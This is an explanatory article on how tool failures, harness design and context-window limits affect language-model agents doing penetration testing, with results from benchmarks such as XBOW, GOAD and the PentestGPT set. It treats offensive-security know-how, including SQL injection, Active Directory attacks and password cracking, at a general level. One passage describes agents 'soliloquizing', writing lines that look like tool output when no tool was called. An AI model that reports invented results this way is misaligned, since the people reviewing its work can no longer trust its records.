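# How tool reliability and context limit language-model agents in cybersecurity tasks

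## What does a security agent depend on besides its model?

A security agent is a language model that works in a loop to test computer systems for weaknesses. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it reaches its goal or runs out of time or money. The model chooses the commands, and ordinary software sends them to a machine, runs them, collects the output and returns some version of it to the model. An agent with a sound plan can therefore fail because a command arrived damaged or a result never came back.

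Penetration testing is much older than language-model agents. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2008, defines it as testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Unlike criminal attackers, the assessors start only after the system's owner has approved the test and its rules.

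### The stages of a penetration test

NIST divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testing begins in the discovery phase, when the tester first interacts with the target. The tester finds out which machines respond, which ports (numbered entrances through which programs accept network connections) are open on them, and which program and version is listening on each port. The tester then checks those programs against databases of known vulnerabilities. People can do the scanning by hand, but they generally use automated tools (Radack, 2008, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*).

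A match in a database shows only that a weakness may exist. In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit the weakness, and success confirms that it exists. The test rarely ends there, because access to one machine often exposes others that the tester could not see before. The tester then goes back to discovery with the new access.

Research on agents uses slightly different names for the stages of a penetration test. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into reconnaissance, enumeration, exploitation and post-exploitation. Reconnaissance means finding out what is running and what may be vulnerable. Exploitation means using a suspected weakness to gain access or show its impact, and post-exploitation covers gaining higher privileges on a machine and moving from there to other machines. Testers search widely during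 reconnaissance and then follow a promising path in depth. Throughout, they have to judge when to give up on a path, and the quality of those judgements is limited by the information they have.

### The parts of an agent

The first language-model systems for security work, in 2023, produced only text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model proposed a command and a human operator typed it in and relayed the output back. The operator could also fix small errors, such as a missing quotation mark or a mistyped address. Later systems gave the model direct access to scanners and command lines, without an operator in between.

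The harness replaced the operator. It is the program around the model that builds the model's prompts, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Papers also call it a scaffold or a client. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a command or function with given arguments. The tools are the programs that do the work, and the execution environment is the machine on which they run. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source security agents in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* and described a common layout in which an orchestrator contains the main loop and a worker runs the tools. The worker is usually the only part that interacts with the target.

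The last part is the context window, the text the model can consider at one time. It holds the task, the tool descriptions, and earlier commands with their results. The model has no other record of the run, so the harness has to send it the history, or a shortened version, at every step.

### One step, from request to result

Suppose the target is a practice machine that runs a remote-login service, an ordinary web server and, on an unusual high port, an administration page that somebody forgot to remove. The agent first has to find out what the machine is running.

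The harness first assembles the prompt, so errors can arise before the model generates any text. If the prompt omits the machine's address or lists scanner options from an older version, the model has to rely on its training data or use steps to find the correct information.

The model then issues a tool call for a port scan. The call may name an option that does not exist. It may also be valid but too narrow. Nmap, the most widely used scanner, tries only the 1,000 most common ports by default, and the administration page may be on a different one. He and colleagues also describe *soliloquizing*, in which the agent writes lines that look like tool output without having called a tool. Unless the harness catches this, the invented scan result stays in the history alongside real ones.

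Next, the harness turns the call into something a computer can run. In the agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined, this is typically a complete command line for Bash, the standard Linux command interpreter, and it usually goes to a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The call passes through a chain of programs, called the execution path, before the target program acts on it. Each step is called a hop, and a hop can alter a correct command. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in coding agents. The environment can also have faults. The scanner may be missing, or the container may lack the network privileges that some types of scan require.

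During the scan, a firewall between the worker and the target hides part of what is there. NIST's guide warns that testers outside a firewall learn far less from scanning than testers inside it. A machine that does not respond to the scanner's probes can look the same as one that is switched off. A scan of all 65,535 ports can also take many minutes, so if the harness ends every call after one minute, the model gets a partial list or nothing.

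The output comes back as text, and there is often more of it than the harness's designer wants to put in the model's context. A scan that also collects version details and page titles can fill several screens for a single machine. Some harnesses keep the beginning and drop the rest. Others, such as EnIGMA, a system in He and colleagues' survey, summarise long output before it reaches the model. Either method can remove the line that matters. Nmap lists ports in numerical order, so a cut at the end removes the highest ports first, and in this example the way in is through one of those. The model can request the missing part if the harness marks the cut, but otherwise the shortened list looks complete.

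Finally, the model reads what it received and picks the next action. A good choice would be to identify the program on the high port, but if the shortened list omits that port, examining the ordinary web server would be reasonable, and somebody reading the log afterwards would find nothing wrong with the reasoning. The model itself is at fault if it receives the line for the high port but misreads it or passes it over for a more familiar service.

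After a hundred steps, an agent's history may no longer fit in the context window, so the designer has to decide what to drop. In D-CIPHER, another agent in the survey, each component that executes commands receives only the five most recent messages. Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT v2 stores hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities in a database outside the context window, and inserts mainly the facts relevant to the current target. It compresses older text as the window approaches 40 per cent full and prunes aggressively beyond 70 per cent. All such schemes depend on guessing what will matter later, and a password found at step 12 may not look important until step 90.

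### Raw shell access and tools with schemas

The simplest way to equip an agent is to give it a shell, so that the model can write any command a human could type at a terminal. Seven of the eight representative systems that Deng and colleagues list work this way. The model can combine programs freely and write small scripts, but it has to get every program's syntax right and interpret results that come back as free text.

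The alternative is to offer separate tools, each with a tool schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments and their permitted types and values. A schema for a port scan might require an address and accept port numbers from 1 to 65,535, so the software can reject a call with no address before running it. Deng and colleagues wrote such interfaces for 38 security tools. Each interface specifies the inputs, a structured form for the output, and the conditions that should hold before and after the call.

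A schema cannot detect that a well-formed address belongs to the wrong machine. It also restricts the model to the options the tool's author foresaw. If the scan tool has no argument for a slower scan, for example, the model cannot request one. The tool's own code also often still builds a shell command behind the typed interface.

Many harnesses reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and the host is the application that runs the model. The host opens one client, or connection, for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, each with a name and an input schema, and then sends calls to them. If a tool also has an output schema, the server must return structured results that fit it.

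In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host keeps the full conversation and servers receive only the information they need. This is sensible for privacy, but a scanning server cannot detect that a request contradicts something the agent found ten steps earlier. The revision of July 28, 2026, the largest since launch according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, also made the core of the protocol stateless, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A tool that needs continuity, for example to keep a login open on the laboratory machine, returns an identifier that the model has to repeat in later calls. If the harness trims the identifier from the history, the agent loses the login even though every program worked as intended.

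MCP also separates protocol errors, in which something is wrong with the request itself, from tool execution errors, in which the tool could not do what the request specified, perhaps because a value was out of range. Under the specification, clients *should* show execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but they only *may* show it protocol errors. A harness can therefore follow the standard and still leave the model with no explanation for a failed call. Neither kind of error helps with a silent failure, in which a tool does something other than what the model requested and reports no error.

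*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) disables shell access, file editing and web search, and gives every agent the same approved MCP tools, which makes the models easier to compare. Each run stops after 200 counted calls on Linux or 300 on Windows. Tool failures can still hurt an agent's results, because a call that fails for a technical reason counts toward the limit.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and three benchmarks

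Commercial penetration tests produce confidential reports about private systems, so researchers mostly measure agents on practice targets. Many of these are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string, the flag. A challenge supplies a description, access to a program or network service, and an automatic check of the answer, so scoring is exact and takes little effort. CTFs are easier than real tests in some important ways. Nobody is defending the target, and the solver knows where it is and that it has an exploitable weakness, which a real system may not have.

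Three benchmarks recur in the research on tools and context. XBOW, named after the security company that commissioned it, has 104 web challenges. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explains that the company gave outside testing firms a list of vulnerability classes to cover and let them design the challenges. One class is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters on a website reaches the database as a command. Because the challenges were new, no model could have memorised the solutions. Memorisation has been harder to rule out since November 2024, when the company published the set and asked developers to keep it out of their training data. According to Deng and colleagues, an XBOW task typically takes 1 to 3 steps, each a distinct stage of exploitation that may require many tool calls.

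The PentestGPT benchmark dates from the original PentestGPT system of 2024. Its 13 machines come from Hack The Box and VulnHub, which provide deliberately vulnerable computers for practice. Each machine has 9 to 22 subtasks, and the agent has to get from reconnaissance to root access (full control of the machine). Walkthroughs for these machines are public, so some of a model's success may come from recalling them.

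GOAD, the Game of Active Directory, is a small imitation of a company network. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across many Windows computers. OWASP's *Game of Active Directory* lists five virtual machines in three domains, or administrative units, which belong to two larger groups called forests. According to Help Net Security's *GOAD*, its creator, Mayfly, a tester at Orange Cyberdefense, built it because the firm needed a test lab and a way to train new testers. Successful attacks take 5 to 10 steps across several hosts. For example, a password from one machine opens a second, which holds what the agent needs for a third. Forgetting a fact therefore harms an agent more on GOAD than on the other benchmarks. Deng and colleagues consider GOAD the closest of the current benchmarks to a real company network, although it leaves out time pressure and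 the deception of employees.

### One zero, several causes

The usual scores on all three benchmarks count outcomes: challenges solved, machines under full control, or hosts compromised out of five. He and colleagues point out that under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that completes every step except submitting the flag gets the same zero as one that never made a serious attempt.

An end-to-end score of zero also doesn't show why an agent failed. Imagine three agents that score zero because they can't get into the laboratory machine. The first had the complete list of ports but spent all its time on the wrong service, so better planning would have helped. The second reasoned well, but the harness had cut the last lines from its list, so a small change to the harness would have helped. The third found the administration page but had no documentation for the obscure software behind it, so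 a manual would have helped. Telling these failures apart takes more evidence, such as a log of what each tool received and returned, or a second run with one part repaired.

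## How many failures come from tools, and how many does better tooling remove?

Published estimates attribute between 20 and 42 per cent of agent failures to tools, and most of the difference comes from what researchers count as a tool failure. Better tooling removes fewer failures than the higher estimate suggests. In the most detailed study, Deng and colleagues, who built PentestGPT v2, attributed 42 per cent of failed runs to missing tools, incorrect syntax, misread output or missing knowledge. In two experiments on XBOW's short web challenges, better tooling removed about 15 per cent of failures in one and about 30 per cent in the other. On GOAD, the imitation company network, it did not help the agent compromise any more machines.

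### Reading 200 failed runs

Deng and colleagues first ran five open-source agents (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise) on XBOW, the PentestGPT benchmark and GOAD, and took 40 failed runs per agent. Two researchers read the logs independently. They used open coding, which means they wrote their own labels for what had gone wrong instead of working from a fixed list, and settled disagreements by discussion.

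The researchers labeled the failures from the logs alone, before changing anything in the agents, and the labels fell into two groups. A failure is a *capability gap* if the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out. For example, an agent might say it will use SQL injection on a login form, then fail because it lacks the necessary program or gets the program's options wrong. A failure is a *complexity barrier* if the agent had adequate tools and knowledge, as its earlier successful tool calls showed, but still lost track of the task.

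| Cause of failure | Share of 200 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **All capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing to one path too early | 16% |
| Exploring without moving on to exploitation | 12% |
| Completing stages but failing to link them | 12% |
| **All complexity barriers** | **58%** |

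Better tooling fixes a smaller share of failures when tasks are longer. Deng and colleagues report that it can fix 68 per cent of failures on XBOW, where tasks are short, but only 21 per cent on GOAD, where attacks are longer. This makes sense because a missing program can stop even a one-step task, while each extra step gives the agent another chance to lose a password or follow the wrong lead.

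The overall figure of 42 per cent therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. If the researchers had sampled in proportion to the number of tasks or machines in each benchmark, about 85 per cent of the runs would have come from XBOW, and capability gaps would have made up at least 58 per cent of the total. Their sample must have been spread more evenly across the benchmarks. Tooling would appear to cause most failures in tests on XBOW alone, but about a fifth in tests on GOAD alone.

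Deng and colleagues do not report how often the two researchers agreed on the cause of a failure before they discussed their labels, or which models produced the 200 runs. The model matters because a weaker one makes more syntax errors with the same tools. They also assign each run only one cause, although a long run can go wrong in several ways.

Capability gaps include some errors made by the model. If a model invents an option that a scanner doesn't have, the scanner is working properly, but Deng and colleagues still count the failure as a capability gap because a better interface could catch the mistake. Conversely, a tool that silently does the wrong thing may leave a log in which the model seems to make a poor choice, and a reader could easily label that a complexity barrier. The 42 per cent is therefore an estimate of how many failures engineering might fix. The study did not measure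 how often a tool misbehaved after receiving a correct command.

### Adding the missing documentation

To check their labels, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it had been missing. Its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27 to 38 per cent, a relative improvement of 41 per cent. This confirms that better documentation and instructions can prevent some failures.

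The gain from documentation is much smaller than the coding of failures suggests. Documentation raised PentestGPT's completion rate from 27 to 38 per cent, which removed 15 per cent of its failures. If better tooling could resolve 68 per cent of those failures, completion would have reached about 77 per cent.

Part of the shortfall arises because documentation cannot help an agent use a program that is not installed. The rest may arise because fixing one failure exposes another. If an agent gets the syntax of its first command wrong, it never reaches the second step, so the log contains no evidence of how well it would have planned that step. With the syntax fixed, the agent may still fail for a different reason. Researchers can test whether the obstacle they labeled was the only one by removing it and running the agent again.

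Deng and colleagues also report that the rate of complexity barriers fell from 58 to 27 per cent when they added a way of assessing task difficulty, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. They mention this result in their introduction but do not describe the experiment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

### The tool layer in PentestGPT v2

PentestGPT v2 does much more than add documentation. Its tool layer is built on 38 typed interfaces that cover reconnaissance, web attacks, network attacks, password attacks, Active Directory and privilege escalation.

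Besides rejecting invalid calls, an interface converts a tool's printed output into structured data. After a port scan, for example, the model receives a list of ports, services and versions instead of having to find them in several screens of text.

Deng and colleagues use the term *skills* for routines that combine several tool calls. A skill contains fallbacks, so if the preferred tool fails, the software tries an alternative without waiting for the model to choose one. The skill also merges the results of several tools into one finding.

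The last part is a reference store of tool documentation, descriptions of known vulnerabilities indexed by software version, and step-by-step guides to common attacks. When the agent encounters an unfamiliar service, the software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. Deng and colleagues left out published solutions to the benchmark machines because they would have contained the answers.

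They think the value of these techniques comes from combining them carefully, because one bad tool call early in an attack can ruin every later step. They don't claim that any of the techniques is new.

### Adding one component at a time

Deng and colleagues ran an ablation experiment to measure what each part of PentestGPT v2 contributes. They used GPT-5.2 in extended-reasoning mode throughout. The starting version had a plain shell, chose each action in response to the latest result, and kept only the most recent part of its history. They then added the tool layer, the planner and the memory system, in that order.

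| Version | XBOW tasks solved | PentestGPT benchmark machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The planner gives each possible attack path a difficulty score between 0 and 1. The score rises if many steps seem to remain, the evidence for the path is weak, the context window is filling up, or earlier attempts on the path have failed. The agent gathers more information when the score is high and tries to exploit what it has found when the score is low. If a path still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the planner drops it. The memory system is a database that stores findings outside the context window.

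On XBOW, the tool layer helped more than any other single component. It cut the plain version's 46 per cent failure rate by 14 percentage points, which removed about 30 per cent of the failures. The tool layer, planner and memory together cut the rate by 31 points, removing 67 per cent of the failures. The log coding had attributed almost exactly that share to tooling alone.

Ordinary variation between trials is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points on XBOW. The final version's best score in three trials was 85 per cent, and its mean was 83 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Deng and colleagues don't report the spread for the intermediate versions.

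### How far the ablation can separate tools from planning

The measured gain from each component depends on the order in which the components were added. With three components, each present or absent, there are eight possible versions of the agent, and the table covers four. The most useful missing version has the planner and memory but only a plain shell. If it nearly matched the full system on XBOW, the tool layer would matter less there than its 14-point gain suggests. A poor result on GOAD would mean that the tool layer does matter there, even though its measured gain was zero.

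The components probably depend on one another. The planner scores evidence from tool output. For example, a software version that matches a known vulnerability counts as 0.5, and a successful login counts as 1. The typed interfaces supply that output in a form that is easy to parse, so some of the planner's gain may depend on the tool layer. Deng and colleagues argue that planning without adequate tooling produces agents that reason well but can't act.

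An ablation of a different agent shows how strongly a component's measured contribution can depend on which other components are present. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that divides work among specialised roles, organises it in a task graph, and passes summaries from one role to the next. On realistic tasks, the full system completed 55 subtasks. Removing one component at a time reduced this to 32 without the roles, 37 without the task graph, and 27 without the summaries. The three losses add up to 69 subtasks, more than the full system completed, so crediting each component with the loss caused by its removal would count some successes more than once. If Kong and colleagues had added the components one by one, as Deng and colleagues did, each component's apparent contribution would have depended on the order in which they were added.

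The GOAD results need particularly careful interpretation because each difference in the column is only one host. The full system compromised the same four hosts in all three trials, so the result is repeatable there, but it comes from only one network. The hosts are also not independent, since a password found on one can give access to another. The score counts only fully compromised hosts, so it would miss partial progress towards a third host.

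Tools may still matter on GOAD despite the zero for the tool layer. Eight of the 38 interfaces are for Active Directory tools, and the planner may have needed them to take the third and fourth hosts. In Deng and colleagues' earlier comparison of agents, Cochise, which has attack functions built for Active Directory, took at least one more host than any of the other four agents with every model tested. This also suggests that tools matter, but Cochise plans differently too, so its tools may not explain the whole difference.

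With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 solved 85 per cent of XBOW, while the best older agent, PentestAgent, solved 61 per cent. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this gap reflects both tool integration and architecture, because each older agent kept its original way of calling tools. The ablation helps a little to separate the two effects. The plain-shell version of PentestGPT v2 was 7 points behind PentestAgent, and adding the tool layer alone put it 7 points ahead. A cleaner test would give PentestAgent the same 38 interfaces and measure the remaining gap.

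### Missing tools and missing knowledge

A capability gap can mean that an agent lacks a working way to run a program or that it does not know a certain weakness exists. The tool layer addresses the first problem with typed interfaces and the second with reference material, but Deng and colleagues did not test the two separately. The documentation experiment comes closest to testing knowledge alone. It used a different agent with a lower starting score, so its gain of 11 points cannot be meaningfully subtracted from the whole layer's 14.

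One PentestGPT v2 case study shows how hard it can be to separate missing knowledge from poor planning. On a machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them. PentestGPT v2 also tried, but its planner moved on after repeated failures. The agent then got past the login using a document from its reference store about a quirk in how the website compared passwords. Both the planner and the document helped, so a researcher reading the original agent's log could reasonably have attributed its failure to either early commitment or missing knowledge.

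The failures that remain in PentestGPT v2 raise the same difficulty. With Claude Opus 4.5, its best model on XBOW, it failed nine tasks. Four required extracting data slowly by timing the server's responses. The other five required combinations of steps that the reference store did not contain. Deng and colleagues attribute these five to a limit on creative reasoning, though they seem to reflect missing knowledge. They give the same explanation for the one machine the agent could not solve in the PentestGPT benchmark. No scanner or manual would have helped on GOAD, where the agent identified the attack it needed for the fifth host but ran out of tokens, the units of text a model processes, before it could carry out the attack.

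Reference material on common weaknesses may matter less with newer models. In ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, a 2026 audit of agent runs, the models were given no testing method, yet most successes began with the model guessing exactly which vulnerability to try on a given page. The agent still needs a working tool to test its guess, so failures from missing reference material and failures from tools could decline at different rates as models improve.

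### Five functions added to older agents

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar question for three older agents, AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal. All three ran on GPT-4 and divided planning, command writing and other jobs among separate modules. The tasks came from deliberately vulnerable machines and ranged from reconnaissance to attacks on Active Directory. The study measured the share of subtasks each agent completed, rather than counting only whole machines.

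They then reported the effect of five additional functions, each added by itself:

- *Global context memory* keeps the results of earlier tasks where every part of the agent can use them.
- *Inter-agent messaging* passes results from one part to another in a structured form.
- *Context-conditioned invocation* controls tool use. It checks the situation before a call and blocks calls that would repeat finished work or make no sense.
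- *Adaptive planning* changes the plan after a partial failure.
- *Real-time monitoring* watches for events on the network so that the agent can react to them.

| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed at the start | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Gain from shared memory (points) | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Gain from messaging | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Gain from control of tool use | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
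| Gain from adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Gain from real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Planning ranks first for two of the three agents and messaging ranks first for PentestGPT, while control of tool use ranks third for all three. The gain from controlling tool use is smallest for PenHeal, which already looked up reference material when it wrote commands and so made fewer syntax errors. These results are broadly consistent with Deng and colleagues' conclusion that tooling helps but leaves much of the problem unsolved. However, the two studies test different things. Typed interfaces affect how an agent writes a call and reads the result, while Huang and colleagues' function determines whether the agent should make the call at all.

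The monitoring result is the clearest example of a missing capability. Some tasks required the agent to intercept traffic between two machines as it passed. All three agents scored zero on these tasks, as did GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash when Huang and colleagues used them without a modular system. An agent that sees the network only through text returned after each command can't react to an event that lasts less than a second, however good its plan. Huang and colleagues report that monitoring resolved this failure and raised each agent's score by five points.

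The gains in the table look like each agent's shortfall from 100 per cent divided among five causes, rather than the results of experiments. For each of the three agents, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100.0 per cent, a total that five separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce even once. The functions also overlap. Shared memory and messaging both stop an agent from losing what it has found, so their separate gains should add up to more than their combined effect. If the figures do divide up the shortfall, they classify failures, much as Deng and colleagues' coding does, and do not measure the effect of adding a function and running the agent again.

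The starting rates are also puzzling because some don't match the results that Huang and colleagues report for seven categories of task. For the three models used by themselves, the simple average of the category results matches the overall rate. For AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, the averages are about 46, 69 and 73 per cent. These are 20 to 27 points above the starting rates in the table, and a lower starting rate leaves more room for improvement.

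Across the seven categories, Huang and colleagues also counted 49 human interventions in AutoAttacker's runs, 34 in PentestGPT's and 5 in PenHeal's. Such interventions can hide tool failures that would have stopped an unattended run.

Their separate list of reasons for failure gives a rough idea of how common tool errors were. Across the six systems, syntax errors appear in 2 to 15 per cent of failures and misunderstood tools in 5 to 20 per cent. In five of the six, the most common reason was that the system at first ignored the correct strategy for guessing passwords. The reasons overlap, so the percentages can't be added to give a total for tools. Huang and colleagues also attribute 57 per cent of invented commands and syntax errors to missing or unclear instructions in the prompt. In an automated agent, the harness writes much of the prompt, so some errors that look like the model's own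 may come from the software around it.

### Where the figure of 19.7 per cent comes from

He and colleagues give a much lower number in their survey of the field, writing that about 19.7 per cent of failures stem from errors in calling tools "rather than reasoning failures". They conclude that tool reliability is a problem independent of the model's ability. They cite the VulnBot paper.

The number in the VulnBot paper describes earlier tests of open models, not VulnBot itself. Kong and colleagues ran these tests before building their agent, to find out why open models failed at penetration testing. They ran Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B five times each on the simpler, artificial tasks from a benchmark called AutoPenBench, for a total of 220 runs, and sorted 203 failures by cause.

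| Cause | Failures | Share of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 86 | 42.4% |
| Failed tool | 40 | 19.7% |
| Wrong command parameters | 39 | 19.2% |
| Misread output | 18 | 8.9% |
| Deadlock | 11 | 5.4% |
| Other | 8 | 3.9% |

The 19.7 per cent figure comes from the row for failed tools, which excludes wrong parameters, although a call with wrong parameters is plainly a tool-calling error. Kong and colleagues describe incorrect tool use and invented parameters as mistakes that language models make when writing commands, and do not contrast these failures with failures of reasoning.

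The study also does not show that tool failures are independent of the model. Failed tools made up 23 of the smaller Llama model's 100 failures and 17 of the larger one's 103. The difference is modest and comes from only two models in the same family, so it is weak evidence for a general conclusion either way.

Most of the disagreement with Deng and colleagues disappears once the categories match. They include incorrect syntax and misread output in capability gaps, while Kong and colleagues count these separately. In Kong and colleagues' data, failed tools and wrong parameters together account for 38.9 per cent of failures, and adding misread output raises the total to 47.8 per cent. Both totals are close to Deng and colleagues' 42 per cent. The match is still rough, because Deng and colleagues also include missing knowledge and used different agents and longer tasks.

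The remaining categories match less closely. Kong and colleagues attribute 42.4 per cent of failures to lost context, while the PentestGPT v2 study attributes 18 per cent to forgetting. But more than half of Kong and colleagues' lost-context cases come from reconnaissance, at the start of a run, when there is little to forget. They explain that the models often misunderstood the initial description and did not run a full port scan. Another researcher might have classified that as a knowledge gap or poor planning.

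The causes of failure also vary by stage of the test, which a single percentage doesn't show. Failed tools account for 3 of the 71 failures in reconnaissance. In the next stage, when the agent scans for vulnerabilities with more specialised programs, failed tools account for 17 of 54 failures and wrong parameters for another 18. In exploitation, failed tools account for 20 of 78.

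## What can happen to a correct command before it runs?

A tool call can go wrong in three places. The model may write a malformed call, such as a scan of port 70,000. The model may write a correct call that other software alters before it reaches the target program. Or the program may receive the correct call and return a wrong result or no result. These faults need different fixes. Clearer instructions, for example, reduce malformed calls, but they can't stop other software from removing a command's quotation marks after the model has written it.

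Studies of agent failures rarely treat a correct command that changes before it runs as a separate kind of fault. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faults found in a review of 55 studies into 36 types. These include faulty tool invocations, faulty tool output and unavailable tools, but not a correct call that is altered on the way to the tool.

### Malformed calls and schema validation

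The usual remedy for malformed calls is schema validation, as in the typed interfaces that Deng and colleagues built. A rejection helps only if the model gets the reason, and harnesses that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may not pass protocol errors to it. MCP's maintainers have therefore accepted a change, set out in *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, that treats invalid arguments as tool execution errors so that the model gets the message and can correct its call.

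Some harnesses enforce the schema while the model is still generating the call. This technique, called constrained decoding, blocks any token that would break the required format. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) reports that restricting the model to the declared tool names eliminates malformed output, which makes small models considerably more accurate.

However, a call in a valid format can still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested constrained decoding on a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid, the constraint changed accuracy by 0.0 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found a loss of accuracy in small models, with valid output rising from 61.5 to 100 per cent while correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. The tasks included Boolean logic and symbolic strings,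 so the loss may differ in size for security commands. The risk still applies to them, because a wrong answer in a valid format passes every check that would have caught a malformed one.

Strict validation can also reject calls whose meaning is clear. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compared rejecting invalid calls with executing the action they evidently stood for. When the researchers merged several tools into one, executing the action raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by 69 points. The rejected calls typically used a tool's name from before the merge. Another model, however, did up to 13 points better when the harness rejected the call and let it try again. A schema can also stop a tester from deliberately sending an invalid network message.

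### A valid call can still hang

Schema validation checks the call but cannot guarantee a reply. In *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues observed that a server can accept a valid call and never reply, using up the rest of the run.

The remedy is a time limit, which the draft Model Context Protocol specification recommends for every request. The limit is hard to choose because most runs of a security tool finish quickly, but a few continue almost indefinitely. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan that normally took less than an hour but once ran for six hours because nothing made one tool stop.

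Noumi and colleagues derive the best time limit from a simple model. It assumes that running times follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a run lasts longer than *t* minutes is proportional to *t* raised to the power −α. A run that has already lasted *t* minutes then has a chance of roughly α/*t* of finishing in the next minute, and this chance shrinks as the run continues. The model treats every minute of running time as equally valuable. If a finished run is worth *v* minutes of running time, waiting another minute is worthwhile only while *v* × α/*t* is greater than 1, so the best limit is α*v* minutes. For example, if α is 0.5 and *v* is 60, the limit is 30 minutes. The values of α in the paper are illustrative, and a builder would have to estimate α separately for each tool.

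### Five hops and four kinds of change

Most of the evidence on altered commands comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied general coding agents, mainly on Windows, and did not test security agents. They treat the model's call, exactly as written, as the intended action. If the model writes bad syntax and the program receives it unchanged, the error is the model's, not the execution path's.

They divide the path of a shell command into five hops:

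1. *Tool serialisation*: the harness packs the call's arguments into a message.
2. *Host wrapper*: the harness places the command inside a longer instruction that starts a shell.
3. *Shell parse*: the shell splits the text into programs, arguments and operators.
4. *Process interface*: the shell and operating system hand the arguments to the program.
5. *Target parser*: the program interprets the arguments.

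At each hop, one piece of software writes the command out and another reads it. Trouble starts when the two follow different rules for quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks. Yang and colleagues found four kinds of change:

- *Quote consumption*: a second parser treats quotation marks inside the text as punctuation and removes them.
- *Re-expansion*: a receiver replaces text that should have stayed as it was. In a Windows batch file, for example, `%PATH%` turns into a list of folders.
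- *Truncation*: part of the command disappears. Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters and merges pairs of backslashes, while the older Windows shell cmd.exe stops at the first line break.
- *Arity change*: an argument splits or disappears, so the program receives the wrong number of them.

Suppose an agent is using JavaScript to print the word "test". The model correctly writes `console.log("test")`, where the quotation marks mark `test` as text. An older version of PowerShell, the Windows command shell, then puts this code on a command line without protecting the inner quotation marks. The next parser treats them as argument boundaries and removes them. JavaScript receives `console.log(test)` and returns an error because there is no variable called `test`.

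The log contains the correct line followed by an error about a missing variable, so the model is likely to rewrite code that was right. If a variable called `test` existed, JavaScript would print its value and report no error.

Agents' commands are often complicated enough for such changes to matter. In SyFI's *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026), 84.2 per cent of 158,610 Bash calls by the coding agent Claude Code combined several programs, with an average of 5.62 programs per call. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share was 28.7 per cent.

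### Observing a hop without running the command

To see what text each program received, Yang and colleagues reran recorded commands using each harness's normal way of starting them, but replaced the program at the end with a *witness*, which reports the text it receives and executes nothing. Running the original programs again might have deleted files or changed a live system.

The researchers put the witness in a startup file that Bash can read before it runs a command. Bash reads this file after the command has passed through the harness's wrapper. To capture what Bash later passes to a program, they used a small stand-in that records the arguments it receives.

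They then compared the sent and received commands using the receiver's parser, since two different texts can mean the same thing. Inside double quotes, for instance, Bash reads `\b` and `\\b` as the same word. A plain text comparison wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

To test the method, the researchers injected known faults at each hop. Of 168 injections, 30 changed what the target received. The method identified the correct hop in all 30 cases and raised no false alarms in the other 138.

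### How often commands changed in real use

The main corpus contains 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows in 261 sessions. Six developers at one company ran the sessions over 11 weeks.

Yang and colleagues calculate rates for *exposed* calls, whose text contains something a hop might alter. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a heredoc (a block of text written inside the command), a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call is exposed if it passes a program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or a space.

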